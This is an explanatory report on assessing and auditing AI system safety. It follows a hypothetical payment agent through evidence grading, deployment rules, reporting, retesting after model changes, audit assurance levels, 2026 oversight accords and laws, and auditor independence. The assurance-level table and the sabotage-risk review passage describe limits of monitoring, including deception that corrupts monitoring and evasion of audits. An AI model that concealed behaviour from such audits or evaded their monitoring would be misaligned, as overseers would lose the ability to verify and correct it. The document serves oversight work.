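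Srivastava has the assessor give each claim a status, then uses eight rules instead of a composite score to determine whether the system may operate. The possible decisions are to deploy it, restrict it, escalate the decision to someone with more authority, fix a problem and retest, or stop.

| Rule | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | A named person has authorised operation, and the authorisation has not expired |
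| 2 | The record states what would invalidate the authorisation and how the company would notice |
| 3 | For full deployment, no important claim is refuted, every prohibition has support, and the thresholds are older than the tests |
| 4 | For full deployment, no claim about a high-consequence harm is unresolved |
| 5 | A restricted system has limits on its scope, exposure, duration and users, and a tested control outside the model blocks any unresolved route to a high-consequence harm |
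| 6 | Every control that the risk argument relies on has evidence of its effectiveness |
| 7 | For high-consequence harms, the evidence doesn't come only from the team that builds or runs the system, and the approver is neither the evaluator nor the business owner |
| 8 | The record gives the remaining risk as an upper bound or admits that nobody can estimate it |

The fourth rule, "Unresolved is not safe", prevents a common error in rollups, where a claim with no bad results counts as a good one. The payment agent's claims for C2 and C8 are both unresolved and concern serious harm, so the rule forbids full deployment, regardless of the 97 per cent average and the excellent result for C1.

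The fifth rule makes it harder than it sounds for the company to start with a small pilot. As with the refund agent, restricting the pilot to a small share of the traffic limits only the scale of the harm and wouldn't close an open route to the bank. C1 can't serve as the tested control because the missing evidence concerns routes that avoid its server. The company could let the agent draft payments on a machine with no connection to the bank and have an employee enter them by hand, but someone would first have to test that the machine has no connection.

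These rules are stricter than the required grades in two ways. If the payment team tested C2 and C8 itself and both passed, the controls would reach E3 and the required-grade rule would give "supported", but under the seventh rule the team's own results wouldn't be enough. The sixth rule also goes beyond the E2 that C3 and C6 need. If the company argues that small frauds are tolerable because the filter and the alerts will stop most of them, it needs to measure how well those controls work.

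The stricter rules may prevent some bad launches, but they will also delay some safe systems. Srivastava proposes a study of whether the rules block decisions that experts consider unsupported without blocking many that experts would accept, but nobody has run it. A system with a perfect record can still be unsafe if the tests were poor, because the rules check only what the record contains.

The head of finance may still accept the risk, for example because the old payment system is about to shut down. Srivastava allows exceptions if the record includes the reason, the approver and an expiry date. An exception doesn't change the status of any claim. The company could launch the agent before anyone had tested C8, but C8 would still be an assumed control, and the overall conclusion would still be "not supported".

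## Reporting the conclusion and keeping it current

The head of finance may give the board one line of the conclusion, and the company's bank or insurer may ask for a page. These readers won't open the test records, so the report has to state what the conclusion covers, how strong the evidence is, and when the conclusion stops being valid.

### What readers need to know

A report on the payment agent should give:

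- the scope, meaning the harms and attackers that the assessment covers and those it leaves out
- the configuration, with version numbers
- the date of the report and of the evidence behind it
- who tested each control, and who paid them
- the number of controls at each evidence grade
- the name of every critical control below its required grade
- anything the assessor couldn't examine, and why

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar contents for audits of companies that develop the most capable ("frontier") AI systems. It proposes that the auditor explain why each item was excluded, for example because the auditor lacked resources or was refused access. A reader can pay for more work if the auditor lacked resources, but a refusal of access is a reason to be suspicious.

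Counting the controls at each grade is better than giving an average, but the report also has to name the critical controls that lack the evidence they need. Six of the payment agent's eight controls have the evidence they need, but that count doesn't show that the other two, C2 (human approval) and C8 (network isolation), are critical.

Many readers will see only a shortened version. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board and relevant executives, and giving the public a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. For the payment agent, the assessor could write the shortest version herself: "Not supported, because two of the three critical controls are untested." If a colleague in marketing writes it, he may use the sentence about 60 failed attacks instead.

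### Two statements from the same facts

The company could publish the following statement without writing anything false:

> The payment agent has eight security controls, with an average effectiveness rating of 97 per cent. An independent team tried 60 times to get a payment past the limit and never succeeded. Every control that we tested in the current configuration passed. Our staff stopped the suspicious payment in every drill, and an outside firm has audited our model provider.

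The 97 per cent figure is the owners' opinion of their own controls, and "every control that we tested" refers to two controls. The drills took place in June, when the agent used a different model. The statement omits human approval and network isolation, so a reader would probably assume that both work.

A fair statement is longer, but it still fits on a page:

> As of 20 October 2026, the evidence does not support letting the payment agent send payments. This conclusion applies to the configuration of 1 October 2026 and to attackers who can email the agent, but not to anyone who has the payment server's administrator password. We are only assuming that two critical controls work, and both need to pass a test. For human approval (C2), we have a policy and an interview, but nobody has measured how many fraudulent payments the approvers miss. For network isolation (C8), we have a diagram that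 nobody has compared with the live network. Of the eight controls, one has passed an independent test (E4), one has passed a test by its operators (E3), four have evidence from inspection (E2) and two have only statements (E1). In the independent test, none of 60 attempts got a payment past the limit (C1), so the upper bound on the success rate is 4.9 per cent (one-sided, 95 per cent confidence), below the threshold of 5 per cent. This result applies only to payments that go through the payment server. We could not examine the model provider's systems, so we relied on its audit report for the period ending 31 March 2026. We will review this conclusion whenever the configuration changes, and by 18 January 2027 at the latest.

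The second statement begins with the conclusion and the two gaps because some readers will stop there. It also reports the good result for C1 in full, with its main limitation.

A supplier that publishes the second kind of statement may look worse than a competitor that publishes the first, even if its controls are better. A buyer can avoid this by asking every supplier for the same items and treating any missing item as a gap.

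### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors express the strength of a conclusion partly through its wording. For reasonable assurance, an auditor does enough work to be highly, but not absolutely, confident and words the conclusion positively, as in "the control operated effectively". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and words the conclusion negatively, as in "nothing came to our attention to suggest that the control did not operate effectively".

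The value of the negative conclusion depends on how hard the auditor looked, though a layperson may find the two conclusions equally reassuring. An assessor who had seen only the diagram for C8 could honestly write that nothing had come to her attention.

The international auditing standard ISA 705 covers cases where auditors can't get enough evidence. If the gap could hide a material error that affects only part of the accounts, they give a qualified opinion, which accepts the accounts "except for" the possible effects of the gap. If the possible effects are both material and pervasive, they give no opinion, which is called a disclaimer. They give an adverse opinion only if they have evidence that the accounts are materially and pervasively wrong.

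The standard is for financial statements, but the distinction is useful for the payment agent. If the only gap were the provider's refusal to show its test records for C7, an assessor might accept the agent's controls "except for" the provider's security. The gap for C8 is pervasive, because an open route to the bank would also bypass C1 and C2. The assessor therefore can't give an opinion on whether the controls as a whole would stop a large fraud, which is different from concluding that they wouldn't.

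Brundage and colleagues want auditors to make "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and cite ISA 705 as a precedent. Their proposal seems to go further than ISA 705, under which an auditor who lacks evidence gives a qualified opinion or no opinion. An adverse inference removes the incentive to hide a bad result, but the report should still make clear that the auditor inferred the problem from a refusal and didn't observe it.

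### Four levels of assurance for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much the auditors took on trust. The levels are for audits of frontier AI developers, so the payment company is most likely to see them in a report from its model provider.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Can detect | Can't detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
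| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks to a few months of tests through the system's interface, some internal documents, and the company's own statements | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, basic safeguard failures, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, and deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months of work with deeper system access, internal records, interviews, and repeats of some company tests | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
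| AAL-3: high | Several years of continuous monitoring, with full access to models and the right to examine anything | Most concealment, and undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or involves several parties, and compromised hardware suppliers | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous verification, including hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new evasion techniques, and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

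The researchers say the cost estimates are loose and very uncertain. In January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, given investment in standard methods and in protecting companies' secrets. AAL-3 seemed to them at least very difficult, and AAL-4 seemed infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

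An AAL describes a whole audit, while an evidence grade describes the support for one claim. A three-week AAL-1 audit could include an independent test that earns E4 for a claim about one safeguard, even if the auditor took the company's word for most other claims. The claims taken on the company's word would still be E1, even though they appear in an outsider's report.

A correct audit can also mislead if readers apply it too broadly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may examine a developer's best-known system and miss a riskier one, perhaps an internal tool with broader permissions. A developer may also protect its public interface well but leave its training infrastructure exposed. For C7, the company should therefore check the scope of a provider's audit as well as its level.

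The paper classifies METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk as one of the first AAL-1 audits. The review came before the paper, so METR did not set out to meet that level, and the researchers applied the label later based on their own judgment. Three of the paper's authors work at METR, so they have an interest in how readers classify its work.

### When evidence stops counting

An accurate report can become misleading within days if someone changes the system. Retesting everything after every change would be safe but very expensive. Srivastava instead proposes a register that records, for each piece of evidence, the configuration it came from, a review date and the components it depends on. The register also marks each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. The effect of a change depends on that marking and on the size of the change:

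| Dependence on the changed component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person checks whether the evidence still holds. If the table requires a retest, the company can't use the evidence for new decisions, such as raising the payment limit, until it repeats the test. The old result may still support an existing authorisation until a stated deadline. Invalid evidence no longer supports the claim, which becomes unresolved.

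These defaults are illustrative, and nobody has validated them. The size of a change can be hard to judge. An engineer who deletes one line from the payment server's code may call it a patch, even though that line might enforce the limit. The company should therefore judge a change's size by what it could affect. That is harder for a model update, because the provider may not explain what it changed.

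The method also depends on an honest and complete list of dependencies. An owner who wants to avoid retests has a reason to leave some out. Srivastava guards against the extreme case by requiring a retest after any change larger than a patch if a record lists no dependencies. The rule would not cover a record that lists three dependencies and omits a fourth, so someone other than the owner should check the list.

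Small changes can also add up. If the prompt is relevant to a test but not critical, the company could edit it fifty times, call each edit a patch, and never have to review the result. Srivastava's table doesn't cover this, so each company has to set its own limit on accumulated changes. The payment company could compare the current prompt with the version it tested rather than with last week's.

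Some evidence should expire even if nobody reports a change, because staff move on and attackers learn. Under Srivastava's rules, an authorisation can't outlast the fixed expiry date of any evidence it depends on. The shortest default schedule applies when the possible harms are severe and the controls lack measured results. It requires a monthly retest of the controls and a new authorisation at least every 90 days. This schedule would probably apply to the payment agent because of C2 and C8. The review date in the sample statement, 18 January 2027, is 90 days after the report.

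Retesting C2 every month would be impractical, because the test of the approvers takes almost three months. The company could run the test continuously and calculate the result each quarter, or plant fewer payments each month as an early warning. But a small monthly sample couldn't show that the miss rate is below 5 per cent.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change. They propose annual or semiannual assessments for areas such as governance, extra reviews after events such as a new release or an incident, and continuous automated monitoring for fast-changing system behaviour. They acknowledge that the field has no agreed rule for how large a change must be to require another review by an auditor.

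### When the model changes

Suppose the provider withdraws the agent's model in November and the company switches to its successor, which is a major change.

The test of C1 may still be valid for the new model. If the team sent its 60 oversized payments directly to the payment server, the model played no part in the test, and the evidence depends on the server's code and settings and on the database that stores the daily total. If these stay the same, the new model doesn't affect the result. The same applies to C4, the data access rules, because the operators used the agent's credentials to request the records themselves.

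The company still has to check what else changed with the model. If engineers gave the new agent another tool or broader permissions, they should record that as a separate change, because it could affect C4 or open a route to the bank that bypasses the server.

Whether a change invalidates a piece of evidence depends on the dependencies listed for it. In the refund agent example, Srivastava marks the evidence from the server-side test as critically dependent on the model, so a major model change invalidates it and leaves the claim that the server rejects over-limit refunds unresolved. The example's markings are illustrative assumptions. Marking the model as critical is cautious, but it may cause an unnecessary retest if the server enforces the limit whatever the model outputs.

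C6, the alerts, is different because its rules may suit only the old model's pattern of payments. If the company marks the model as relevant, the table requires a retest. The June drills would now be two models old. They would still get an E2 on the E scale, which is less strict than the table, but the company should repeat them before relying on C6 to limit small frauds.

In Srivastava's example, the monitoring drill needs only a review after a major model change. That might be reasonable for an alert that compares completed refunds with a fixed limit, but not for one that looks for unusual behaviour.

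If C3, the email filter, uses the agent's model, the change is critical and the old results become invalid, but the old results may be unaffected if the filter uses its own model. Someone should check that the logs for C5 still contain the fields an investigator needs, and that the provider's audit report for C7 covers the service that runs the new model.

The new model doesn't change the evidence for C2 and C8, which is only E1 anyway. But if the company has started planting payments to test the approvers, it may have to restart the test, because the new model might write more persuasive explanations with its payment requests and approvers might then miss more fraud.

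### Who now asks for outside assessment

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

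The outside assessor has to determine whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This wording doesn't specify how much a control has to achieve, so the assessor still needs a claim with a threshold. For example, even an approver who accepts every payment may be operating the control as intended.

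None of the four commitments includes a scale for grading evidence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories didn't agree on a common auditor or a single testing method, though they will meet to develop standards. One company could therefore commission attacks on its safeguards while another has an auditor read its policies, and both could report having kept their commitment.

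Illinois will require outside audits of large frontier AI developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law, SB 315, was signed on 6 July 2026 and takes effect in January 2027, with annual audits starting on 1 January 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audit requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

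Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. All three sources are from law firms, which can earn fees from helping companies comply, but the dates and thresholds they report are easy to check.

LegiScan's summary of *IL SB0315* (2026) describes audit requirements for access, reporting, record-keeping and publication. It doesn't mention grades of evidence, although the law or later guidance could be more specific. An auditor could confirm that a developer has complied with the law without showing that the developer's safeguards would stop an attacker.

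In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed one law on standards for independent verification organisations and another that creates a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). He also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether the state should define an adequate AI audit.

Better rules for auditors can't make up for weak tests. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that AI companies and outside evaluators consider current methods far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it was very difficult to make results informative outside the settings tested.

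### Independence and pay

Evaluators usually sign contracts with the companies they assess. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes several resulting conflicts of interest. An evaluator may depend on regular work from one AI company, own shares in it, or hope for a job there. The paper cites Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions in consulting fees from it before Enron collapsed in the early 2000s.

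It helps to require that an auditor's payment not depend on the result, but Brundage and colleagues point out that the auditor may still want the next contract. In other fields, regulators treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than about 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. That limit may be hard to meet in frontier AI because there are few developers. Many experts also own shares in AI companies, so excluding them all could leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and require others on the team to disclose theirs.

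They also don't consider a company's internal audit department independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own. Srivastava would let internal audit verify a control if the department has its own reporting line. The right view depends on who will use the result. The head of finance could reasonably rely on internal audit to test C8, but an outside bank has more reason to ask for an outside tester.

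Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the White House accord for not defining who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She recommends minimum qualifications for assessors and, where appropriate, accreditation. Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from such rules, so her recommendation deserves more scrutiny than her description of the gaps, which fits the text of the accord.

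People also disagree about where auditors should work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, with access similar to what the companies' own risk teams have. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes two critics, Maurice Chiodo and Lilian Edwards, who fear that embedded auditors would come to see the staff as friends. Chiodo is a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, and Edwards is a law professor who directs a consultancy. Both may have a professional interest in how companies organise audits.

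Yet Chiodo also argues that auditors need access to people more than to documents, which is hard to get from a distance. A company could rotate the auditors, or have a second team outside the company review their conclusions. Either would cost more, and qualified people are already scarce.

Staff may also hesitate to talk to outsiders. OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, an assessor who relies on interviews should ask what staff are allowed to tell her and whether a manager will be in the room.

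The final disagreement is over publication. Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators could publish their findings, but Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information. Anthropic couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any such right to redact defeats the purpose, and Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial.

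Some redaction is probably necessary because a report explaining how to bypass C1 would help thieves. The Financial Express opinion piece *Question mark over AI giants' audits* suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise could decide what to withhold. The public version would still contain the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and a note of any material disagreement. Someone would have to appoint and pay the reviewer.
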